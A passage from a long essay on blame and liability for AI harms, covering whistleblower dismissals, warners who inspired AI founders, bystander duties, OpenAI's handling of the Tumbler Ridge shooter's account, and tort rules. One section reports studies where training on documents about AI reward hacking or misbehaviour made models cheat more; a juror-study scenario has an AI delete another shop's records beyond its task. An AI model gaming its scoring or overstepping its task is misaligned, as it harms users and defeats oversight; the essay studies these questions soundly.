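Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the July break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak believes OpenAI fired them both for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

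It is unclear whether the three were whistleblowers before their dismissal. If OpenAI had authorised them to talk to METR, they were using an approved channel. If they sent METR material that the company had forbidden them to share, they went outside that channel and would need a justification, such as a serious danger that their managers had ignored. Judging this requires knowing what they shared, what the policy said and whether they had raised the matter internally first. OpenAI knows these facts and could describe the breach in general terms without repeating the secret, but it has not done so, and has therefore only partly accounted for the dismissals.

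Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real policy, enforce it against people who broke it, and still frighten its other employees. That fear would weaken the case for requiring employees to exhaust internal channels before going public, because De George's third condition is fair only if people can use those channels safely.

### Warnings that inspire founders

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was taunting Yudkowsky as well as praising him, since Yudkowsky had been trying to prevent almost exactly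 this.

In an earlier case, Szilard drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American project to build one, and Szilard later petitioned against the bomb it produced. Ambitious people who hear that a technology could be immensely powerful have a reason to want it, and a reason to hurry if they also hear that a rival might get it first.

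The founders decided for themselves, and they are no less responsible because somebody inspired them. Yudkowsky says he told Altman and Musk that their plan was foolish, and somebody who reads a warning and does the opposite can't pass the blame back to its writer. But responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so the founders' responsibility doesn't show that Yudkowsky has none. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether he could and should have known that he was contributing.

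Whether Yudkowsky is to blame depends on which of his actions we mean. Publishing an argument that AI could be dangerous gives readers a reason for caution, even if some ignore it. Introducing founders to investors is much more like ordinary help. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through Yudkowsky and his institute's conference. A race between companies was harder to foresee in 2010 than it is now, which partly excuses him, but a warner who did the same today would have very little excuse.

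Altman's claim is also hard to test, because nobody knows whether the field would have moved more slowly without Yudkowsky or at the same speed with less thought about the danger. Chips and data were improving regardless of what he wrote, and other people wanted to build AGI without having read him. His writing also drew many researchers into safety work.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

Language models learn from text written by people, including many descriptions of AI turning against humanity. Some researchers worry that models will learn from these descriptions to behave the same way, in which case people who warn about AI could help cause the harm they warn about.

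Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in January 2025. They trained some models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, and others on documents claiming that it rarely does. The first group became more inclined to cheat, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Further training of the kind used for commercial products removed the most serious effects.

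In January 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with different amounts of writing about AI. They then gave the models situations where an AI could behave well or badly. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI raised this to about half, and filtering out discussion of AI lowered it to about a third. Adding documents in which AI behaved well lowered it to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

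So some evidence supports the charge. But these models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers deliberately added the documents in large numbers, so we can't infer from the results how much harm an essay or a novel does. The experiment also suggests a better remedy than silence. Builders choose their models' training data, so they can filter out frightening stories or add good examples. If they do neither, they are more to blame for the result than the novelists are.

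Telling people to stop discussing the danger would also deprive the public of the discussion to protect a product from it. Warners can reasonably do instead what researchers who publish tests of dangerous behaviour often do, which is to include a distinctive string of characters so that builders can find the material and leave it out of training. This takes almost no effort, and someone who knew about the problem and didn't bother would deserve mild criticism.

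### The lives that delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it he says that people will die if AI is slowed down, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

"Murder" is the wrong word for what campaigners for a delay do, because they don't intend anyone to die and don't give anyone a disease. If failing to produce a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who backed a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine would be a murderer.

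Andreessen's point is better than his language. If campaigners win a delay and a cure arrives a year late, they are causally responsible for some of the deaths in that year, and they can't dismiss those deaths by saying they meant well. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether the evidence they had justified the delay. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a year's delay could be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but a delay that achieved nothing would only lead to more deaths.

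A false alarm isn't always a mistake. Suppose the hospital agent would save one life over six months by spotting urgent cases sooner, but might kill ten patients. The engineer's objection would delay it for six months and remove that risk. If the probability of the ten deaths is *p*, objecting saves 10*p* lives on average and loses one, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 10%. At 20% the engineer should object, even though four times out of five the agent would have been harmless and a patient will have died because of the delay.

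The calculation leaves out that a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was defensible and did little harm in itself, but people have cited it ever since as a reason to dismiss such warnings. Warners can limit this loss of trust by giving a probability, saying what would change their minds, and admitting it when a danger doesn't appear. Someone who predicts disaster from every new model and never revises the prediction is as careless as someone who dismisses every warning.

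### The firebomb at Altman's house

Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn the building down.

Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI, advocated killing the heads of AI companies, and listed names and addresses. In April he faced state charges including attempted murder and arson, and federal charges over the firebomb. His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him.

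Altman wrote that day that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", and mentioned an "incendiary" article about him. *The New Yorker* had just published a long investigation of his honesty. He later said he regretted using the word "incendiary". Others in the technology industry blamed the people who talk about extinction.

The accused had taken part in online forums run by campaign groups. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, condemned the attack. It said he had posted a few dozen messages in its forum over about two years, and that none explicitly called for violence. Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked whether he would be banned for talking about violence and was told he would be.

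*Incitement* means urging people to commit a crime. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American law lets the government punish advocacy only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The moral standard can be lower, and a person who tells followers that executives deserve to die shares the blame if one of them acts on it. Nothing the campaign groups are known to have said to the accused comes close to this, and prosecutors say he advocated murder himself.

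The argument from foreseeable influence is harder to dismiss. If millions of people hear that a few companies may kill their children, one or two will predictably consider violence. But the same is true of truthful reporting about war, abortion or polluted water, and we don't usually think reporters should keep quiet. Because the risk is foreseeable, though, campaigners have a duty to take care in how they warn. They should say plainly that violence is wrong, remove people who propose it, and avoid publishing anyone's address. The campaign groups seem to have met most of this duty, but people who call every employee of an AI company a murderer do not meet it.

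*Mere association* is not grounds for blame. Thousands of people have posted in the same forums and hurt nobody. Someone's membership in a group might be evidence that the group influenced them, but it isn't a wrong done by the group.

The builders can't easily blame warnings of extinction for the firebombing of Altman's house, because some of them have given the same warning. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If saying this made a person responsible for the attack, Altman would share responsibility for it, which is absurd. Andreessen's manifesto needs at least as much care as the warnings, since a reader who took it literally would conclude that campaigners for a pause are killing people.

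## What users, citizens and officials owe as bystanders

Most people who hear a warning about AI don't act on it. They haven't built the technology or paid for much of it, so if they are to blame at all, it is for an *omission*, a failure to do something they should have done.

Most of the things people fail to do don't matter morally. If a gardener agrees to water a neighbour's roses and forgets, the gardener is to blame when they die. King Charles didn't water them either, and they would have lived if he had, but nobody blames him, because he had no duty to. People are to blame for failing to help only if they have a duty to help, know about the danger (or have good reason to look into it), are able to help, and wouldn't have to sacrifice too much to do so. Someone who lets a toddler drown in a shallow pond to keep a suit dry meets all four conditions. Someone asleep on the bank doesn't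 know about the danger, and someone who can't swim can't help if the pond is deep.

Strangers have a moral duty to make easy rescues, but the law doesn't always enforce it. France and Germany make it a crime to ignore a person in danger when helping would be safe. Most English-speaking places impose a duty to rescue only on people with a special role or relationship, such as lifeguards and parents.

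A citizen who worries about AI usually has trouble with the ability condition, because one person can't pass a law or halt a release.

### Strangers in a subway car

Virginia Held's 1970 argument is about people who could prevent a harm together but not alone. In her example, strangers in a subway car watch one person beat another. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, uses a version in which the attacker is stronger than any single passenger but two could stop him. Nobody has to tackle him alone, but anyone could turn to the next passenger and say "Let's stop this, shall we?" If they all look away, Held thinks the group is to blame for failing to act, and every member shares the blame, perhaps unequally.

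Schmid objects that one passenger might call the police and plead with the others for help while they avoid eye contact. The group still failed to act together, but blaming the passenger who tried would be wrong. Schmid concludes that they all share the failure but the blame shifts to those who refused. It may be simpler to say that Held was wrong about "every member". Either way, someone who campaigned for limits on AI and lost isn't to blame for the lack of limits.

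Held's argument applies only where a reasonable person would find it obvious what to do. In another of her examples, three pedestrians find a man bleeding under a collapsed building, can't agree on how to free him, and do nothing until he dies. Because no method was obviously right, they aren't to blame for failing to use a particular one, but they are to blame for not finding some way to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that such people are responsible for failing to become "an organized group capable of taking action".

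The danger of extinction from AI is less obvious than a beating. Experts as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about it, and those who accept it disagree about what to do. So citizens are more like the pedestrians than the subway passengers, because it is fairly obvious that people need a way to decide how much risk to accept when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone. Smaller dangers can be obvious, though. After the break-in at Hugging Face, few people would deny that a company should monitor agents it is testing for hacking ability.

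Unlike the pedestrians, most citizens already have an organised group that can decide, their government. Schmid points out that such organisations make individual duties lighter, since people who see a fire need only call the fire service. In much of the world no agency yet has the job of stopping a dangerous AI release, so citizens' main duty is to make some effort to get one set up.

### Why bystanders hold back

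In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané invited students to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. One of the voices was a recording of someone who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Some students thought only they could hear it, and others thought one or four other people were also listening.

| Others thought to be listening | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Average delay |
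|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*. When the experimenter came in, many of the students who had done nothing were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right. Their concern makes them less blameworthy than people who didn't care, but "I thought somebody else would go" is still a weak excuse from someone who couldn't know whether anybody had gone.

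A large crowd isn't necessarily bad for the victim. If five people had really been listening and each had independently had a 31% chance of seeking help in time, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84,

almost the same as with a single listener. Evidence from real streets is more encouraging still. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. The more people were present, the more likely it was that someone would help.

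This good news doesn't carry over well to AI, because one helper is rarely enough to change a law or a company's plans, and diffusion of responsibility does far more damage when many people have to act. If saving the seizure victim had required three of the five listeners, the chance of success would have been only about 18%.

Disputed risks also resemble the situation in another of Latané and Darley's experiments, in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When two actors sat beside them and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. The students seem to have taken the actors' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. People who see their colleagues using AI without concern may make the same understandable inference, but their colleagues may be relying on their calm in return. Citizens also have less excuse than the students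 in one respect, because they have had years to read about the subject and the students had only minutes to react.

### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong idea for harms that millions of people help to produce by following ordinary rules. Her main example was sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt takes part in the system that makes sweatshops profitable. On Young's *social connection model*, people who contribute to an unjust system share a forward-looking responsibility to change it together, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. People who do wrong directly, such as a factory owner who locks the fire exits, are still to blame in the usual way.

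How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. People with more power over the system should do more, such as a hospital group that buys millions of dollars' worth of AI software. So should people with what Young called privilege, meaning those who gain from the system, such as a consultant who has doubled her income with AI. People whom the system harms, such as an illustrator losing work to AI, have an interest in changing it and so a reason to take part. People who already belong to an organised group have the advantage of collective ability. A nurses' union, for example, can act without first having to find its members.

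Giving the illustrator any responsibility may seem unfair. Young gave victims some responsibility partly because they understand the harm best and reforms designed without them often fail to help. That is a sensible reason to involve victims, but someone who has just lost their livelihood has a good excuse for leaving the campaigning to others.

Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that the model lets people off too easily. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to act now and does nothing can later be blamed for it. Young was willing to criticise such people but not to call them guilty. Nussbaum seems right, at least where someone had a clear opportunity and ignored it. Companies may also use the language of shared responsibility to draw attention away from their own decisions, although Young's model gives them no excuse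 for doing so.

The opposite objection is that the model is too demanding. The same person may be connected to injustices in clothing, meat, fuel and phones as well as AI, and can't campaign about them all. Young largely let people choose where to put their effort. In Philosophy Talk's *Are We All to Blame?* (2020), the philosopher Marion Smiley suggests that people should act only up to the point where they would have to sacrifice something equally important, such as looking after their children. She expects more of academics with secure jobs and free time, and doesn't blame people who work eighteen hours a day. Taken literally, even this limit is very demanding, since most leisure is less important than preventing a catastrophe. A more realistic minimum would be to learn a little about the subject and act when an easy, useful opportunity comes up.

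### Guilt after a national crime

Germans faced a much darker version of this problem in 1945. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had stayed in Germany with his Jewish wife, distinguished four kinds of guilt in lectures he published the next year.

| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victors |
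| Moral | One's own acts, including going along with orders | One's conscience, and close friends |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do everything one could for fellow human beings | God |

Political guilt in Jaspers's sense is close to legal liability. Germans who had opposed Hitler still had to help pay for the damage, even though they were not morally at fault. Metaphysical guilt is stranger, because Jaspers thought people could have it merely for surviving when their neighbours were murdered.

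Hannah Arendt, who had been Jaspers's student, distrusted claims of collective guilt. "Where all are guilty, nobody is," she said in a 1968 lecture. She thought guilt singles people out for what they did, and that a whole nation's confession can shield the murderers. But she accepted that citizens have a political responsibility for what their country does in their name. Jaspers also denied that a whole people could be guilty of a crime, so their views were closer than her remark suggests.

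Arendt's warning applies to blaming "humanity" for reckless AI development, because such blame makes it harder to ask who left a particular monitor switched off. Smiley thinks Arendt excused too many people because she overemphasized how society shapes them and didn't expect them to judge a regime critically. We can address both concerns by asking what each bystander could actually have done.

### Users, customers and voters

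Someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes has very little power over the company that runs it. Giving up the chatbot would barely affect the company's plans, and the recipes endanger nobody. As a user, that person owes little beyond ordinary care in using the product and perhaps reporting it when it does something dangerous.

A paying customer is also a very small funder. One person's subscription matters little, but before renewing a contract, a bank or a health service can ask a company what happened in its recent safety incidents. In the hospital case, the managers who installed the agent weren't really bystanders. They had a duty to their patients and could have asked the company about its tests and kept a backup network.

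Voters together have more influence than customers do, and many of them are worried. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. On November 3, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The opponents talked mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about catastrophic risk. But they weaken the excuse that ordinary people can't organise against powerful technology companies, because people did so quickly once the effects were local and they had a specific measure to vote on.

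A single vote can matter even though it will almost certainly not decide an election. If, to use invented figures, a vote has a one in 10 million chance of being decisive, and the better candidate's policies would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, those policies would save 800,000 lives on average. A vote for that candidate would then save 0.08 of a life on average, which is a lot for an hour's effort. This calculation doesn't help a voter who can't tell which candidate is better. But a voter who studied the question and chose badly is much less to blame than one who never tried to find out.

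Legislators have the clearest duty, because deciding such things is their job and they have staff to investigate them. The legislator in the hospital case who let the safety bill lapse can't plead ignorance if they simply didn't read it. A legislator who read it and thought it would do more harm than good has a proper defence.

Some legislators oppose limits on AI because other countries might not adopt them. Schmid describes a similar situation from a thought experiment by Sara Rachel Chant. Three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child needs the last sip from each of their flasks, but anyone who lowers a gun may get shot. Chant argues that the three are jointly responsible for the child's death, although none is individually responsible. Governments are in an easier position because they can negotiate limits before adopting any, so a government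 that never tries has a weak excuse.

### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

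O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered referring it to the police but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the account holder had opened a second account.

Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated calling them and decided against it. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says that some of those employees recommended alerting the police and leaders overruled them. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit against the company that Altman was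 one of those leaders, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If leaders did overrule them, the employees who argued for alerting the police did much of what their position required, and more of the responsibility lies with the leaders.

A telephone company that carries a threatening call without listening to it is an ignorant bystander. OpenAI's position was different because its own product was taking part in the conversations. If the company was ever a bystander, it stopped being one when its staff read them. The staff then knew what hardly anyone else knew, and they could have called the police with little effort. By banning the account, the company had also accepted that it had to deal with the matter. The ban alone was a poor way to protect others, because it stopped the company from seeing what the user wrote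 on that account and alerted no one who could check on her.

None of this proves that the decision was blameworthy. Many people, including novelists and people in distress, write about violence without intending any, and a visit from armed police can do harm. Hindsight can also easily make the warning signs seem more alarming than they were in June 2025, and no one can be sure that the police would have prevented an attack eight months later. Blame depends mostly on what the conversations contained and how seriously the reviewers took them.

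O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. O'Leary dated the company's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", but Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and reported no answer. If the new criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and the police might have heard about this one in time. Failing to recheck those accounts would then be a separate omission, harder to excuse than the original judgement.

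In April 2026 Altman published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". An apology needn't admit fault, as Williams's lorry driver shows, but Altman apologised for a particular omission, which suggests he thought the company should have acted differently. By Kiener's standard, he began to answer for that omission. OpenAI has been less open in court. It asked to keep the chats sealed, partly because of the police investigation. On December 3 a judge rejected the blanket request, noting that neither the Canadian police nor any other provincial government body had asked for secrecy. She allowed narrow redactions for weapons instructions and references to other people.

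### The therapist's duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional with good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person (Lior 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*). Warning the victim or telling the police can be enough. Most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

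OpenAI argues that it has no duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's distinction between itself and a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are a fair answer to the charge that the chatbot simply encouraged her, though *Mother Jones* reported that it also advised her on avoiding moderation. They give OpenAI less support on the duty to warn, because each refusal was also a sign that something may have been wrong.

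Legally, OpenAI may be right about *Tarasoff*. A therapist has a recognised relationship with a patient, and courts have been reluctant to extend the duty to threats against nobody in particular. Morally, the lack of a named victim matters less. A company may not know whom to warn, but the police don't need a victim's name to visit the person making the threats.

Lior finds the argument for extending the duty to AI companies appealing, partly because they owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. But she notes that even trained professionals are bad at predicting violence, and that an AI company has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 50 out of 500 million users are planning a massacre, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It will flag 45 planners and about 500,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then clear 99%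 of the innocent people, about 5,000 will still be flagged, or more than a hundred for each planner. These numbers are a strong argument against sending every flag to the police, but a much weaker argument for staying silent about an account that a dozen employees thought worth debating.

A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about threats. Lior would impose the duty only after a system has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. A company could avoid that duty by hiring fewer reviewers, so the duty would need to be paired with a duty to review serious flags. According to a lawsuit that Lior describes, Google flagged one man's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it, and he later killed himself. If that is accurate, Google shouldn't be better off for having done less than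 OpenAI did.

A clear legal threshold would make these cases easier to judge, and it is up to legislators to set one. Eby called for a national standard in February 2026, and that month Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its safety procedures quickly or face legislation (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures*, 2026). The resulting Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have protocols for crises involving violence or self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill at the start of December, and Geist complained that it leaves many issues to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

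The bill's ban on social media for children under 16 has attracted much of the attention. But the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC points out that restricting access doesn't settle what AI companies should do when they detect alarming behaviour by users of any age. Canadian legislators can no longer say, as they could before February, that few people have noticed this gap. Ten months isn't long to spend on a complicated law, but they would have no good excuse for passing one that left the gap open.

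## Dividing blame and dividing costs

A law like Canada's Bill C-34 can set rules for AI companies, but if one of them fails and people get hurt, somebody still has to decide who pays. Deciding who is to blame doesn't settle this. If two gunmen shoot the same man, each can be fully to blame for his death. But if his family has lost $1 million, the gunmen owe $1 million between them, not $1 million each. Compensation therefore needs shares that add up to the total. Neither Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1) measure nor Collins and de Haan's overlapping blame provides such shares.

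### How courts split a bill

American juries often assign each party a percentage of the fault, and a legal rule then turns the percentages into money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the main rules with a $100,000 injury. Under *comparative fault*, a victim who is 1% at fault receives $99,000. Under the older and harsher rule of *contributory negligence*, the same victim receives nothing. Many states compromise by refusing compensation only to victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%.

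Other rules divide the damages between defendants. Suppose a blameless victim loses $100,000, and a rich defendant is 20% at fault and a penniless one 80%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own percentage, so the victim gets $20,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $100,000 from the rich defendant, who can then demand *contribution*, or repayment of the other's share. That claim is worthless if the other defendant has no money, so some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose fault passes a threshold, such as 51%.

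These rules are hard to apply if nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and a shot from one of their guns injured his eye. California's supreme court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his.

Judith Sindell said that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriages, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell which one had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Mosk (1980) ruled for the majority that she could sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. One company had already done so by showing that it made no DES until after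 Sindell was born.

Under this rule, *market-share liability*, a company with 10% of the sales pays 10% of each victim's damages, rather than all the damages of 10% of the victims. If many people sue, the total it pays should roughly match the harm it caused. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company would have to pay even when it had most likely played no part in the plaintiff's illness. That is a good reason not to blame the company for her tumour, but a weaker reason not to make it pay if it carelessly sold the same dangerous drug to other people's mothers.

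Market-share liability would suit only a few AI cases. DES pills were interchangeable, but AI systems differ in how safe they are, so dividing the cost by sales would overcharge a careful company. The rule would fit better if several firms sold copies of the same open model and nobody could tell whose copy caused the harm.

Mosk refused to go further and make every manufacturer liable for following the industry's poor safety standards. One of his reasons was that there were 200 manufacturers, whereas the court that had suggested such a rule was dealing with six makers of blasting caps. Another was that the government largely set the standards for drugs. Neither reason helps the leading AI companies much, because there are few of them and they mostly set their own standards.

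### Shapley shares

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among people who produced it together. Each person's share is the amount they add to the total when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose a project needs a lab and at least one of two funders, A and B. There are six possible orders.

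| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the project possible |
|---|---|
| Lab, A, B | A |
| Lab, B, A | B |
| A, Lab, B | Lab |
| A, B, Lab | Lab |
| B, Lab, A | Lab |
| B, A, Lab | Lab |

The lab completes the project in four of the six orders and each funder in one, so the lab's share is 2/3 and each funder's is 1/6. The three shares add up to 1, as shares of a bill must.

The shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If A and B merged into one fund, that fund would be as necessary as the lab and its share would be 1/2, compared with 1/3 for A and B combined when they were separate. A fund could therefore reduce its share by splitting in two.

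A more serious problem is that Shapley shares don't depend on what people knew or intended. If funder A had read alarming test results and funder B had seen only forged ones, each would still owe 1/6. The method measures contributions, so a court that used it to divide damages would need to decide separately whether anyone had acted wrongly.

### Who pays for the ten deaths

In the hospital case, suppose that the ten patients' families are owed $10 million and sue the company, the hospital and both investment funds. Suppose also that a jury finds the company 70% at fault for releasing the agent with too little testing, and the hospital 20% at fault for having no backup network. The jury finds Fund A 10% at fault because it had seen poor test results and pressed for an early release, and Fund B 0% at fault because it only invested.

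The patients did nothing wrong, so comparative fault does not reduce their award. Shareholders don't normally have to pay for harm their company causes, and Fund A owes money here only because of its own conduct. The columnist and the legislator would almost certainly owe nothing in law, even if they deserve some blame.

| | Equal shares | Shapley shares | Jury's percentages | Joint and several liability, company insolvent |
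|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2.5m | $4.17m | $7m | $0 |
| Hospital | $2.5m | $4.17m | $2m | $6.67m |
| Fund A | $2.5m | $0.83m | $1m | $3.33m |
| Fund B | $2.5m | $0.83m | $0 | $0 |

Equal shares are simple but give Fund B the same share as the company that released the agent. The Shapley shares assume that either fund's money would have been enough and that the deaths required both the company's work and the hospital's decision to install the agent. The hospital then owes as much as the company, because carelessness does not affect the Shapley shares. The jury's percentages match fault much better.

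But suppose the company has no money or insurance. Under proportionate liability, the families would get only $3 million. A 51% threshold wouldn't help them either, since the only defendant above it is the one that can't pay. Under full joint and several liability, they can demand the whole $10 million from the hospital. Courts usually divide an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The hospital was twice as much at fault as Fund A, so it can recover a third of the $10 million from the fund.

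The hospital pays two-thirds of the bill although it was only 20% at fault. It is no more to blame than it was when the company could pay, but somebody has to bear the missing $7 million. Mosk's principle in *Sindell* was that careless defendants should bear a loss before an innocent victim does. That principle is persuasive if the hospital was seriously careless. It would be much harsher on a hospital that was 1% at fault, especially if the money came out of the budget for treating other patients.

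### Where jurors put the machine's share

The imaginary jury gave the agent no share of the fault, but real jurors might want to give it some. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when jurors can't assign fault to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits over $100,000 losses. In one, an AI system asked to speed up a restaurant's website deletes another shop's records from a shared server. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later gives long excerpts to strangers.

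Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault. They then learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one lawsuit. They did so in 97 verdicts. In 71 of these (73%), at least some of the system's share went to the victim or the user, though one might expect the company to take it on, much as employers pay for their employees' mistakes.

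Some of this may be rescaling. Three participants began with the same split for the leaked novel: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. They revised it in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

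The participant in the last row assigned less fault to the company once the machine could no longer be blamed. Under comparative fault, that revision would cost the victim $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that fault moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), even after allowing for proportional rescaling. Singhal worried that blaming a model protects the people who made it. It seems some of this protection can remain even after jurors learn that they can't blame the model.

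The study also tested whether participants would adjust their percentages to get a victim past a legal threshold, and few did. Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they made verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold about 4 percentage points more common.

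Among the exceptions, one participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51% by assuming something that wasn't in the story. Nobody who explained such a change mentioned the legal rule.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless AI companies and careless users jointly and severally liable, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since participants didn't know whether any defendant was unable to pay. Jurors who suspected that only the company had money would have more reason to invent fault on its part. The proposal also wouldn't help victims who take on the machine's share of the fault, because comparative fault reduces their award whoever pays it.

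### Paying without proof of carelessness

The jury's percentages would matter less under strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The owner of a pet tiger is strictly liable if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should apply the same rule to developing the most advanced AI.

Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. He expects courts to likewise ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released a system nobody understood.

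Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law can already apply to such decisions. For example, a Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaks its duty of care by knowingly selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless, or the judge could require the developer to prove that it hadn't been.

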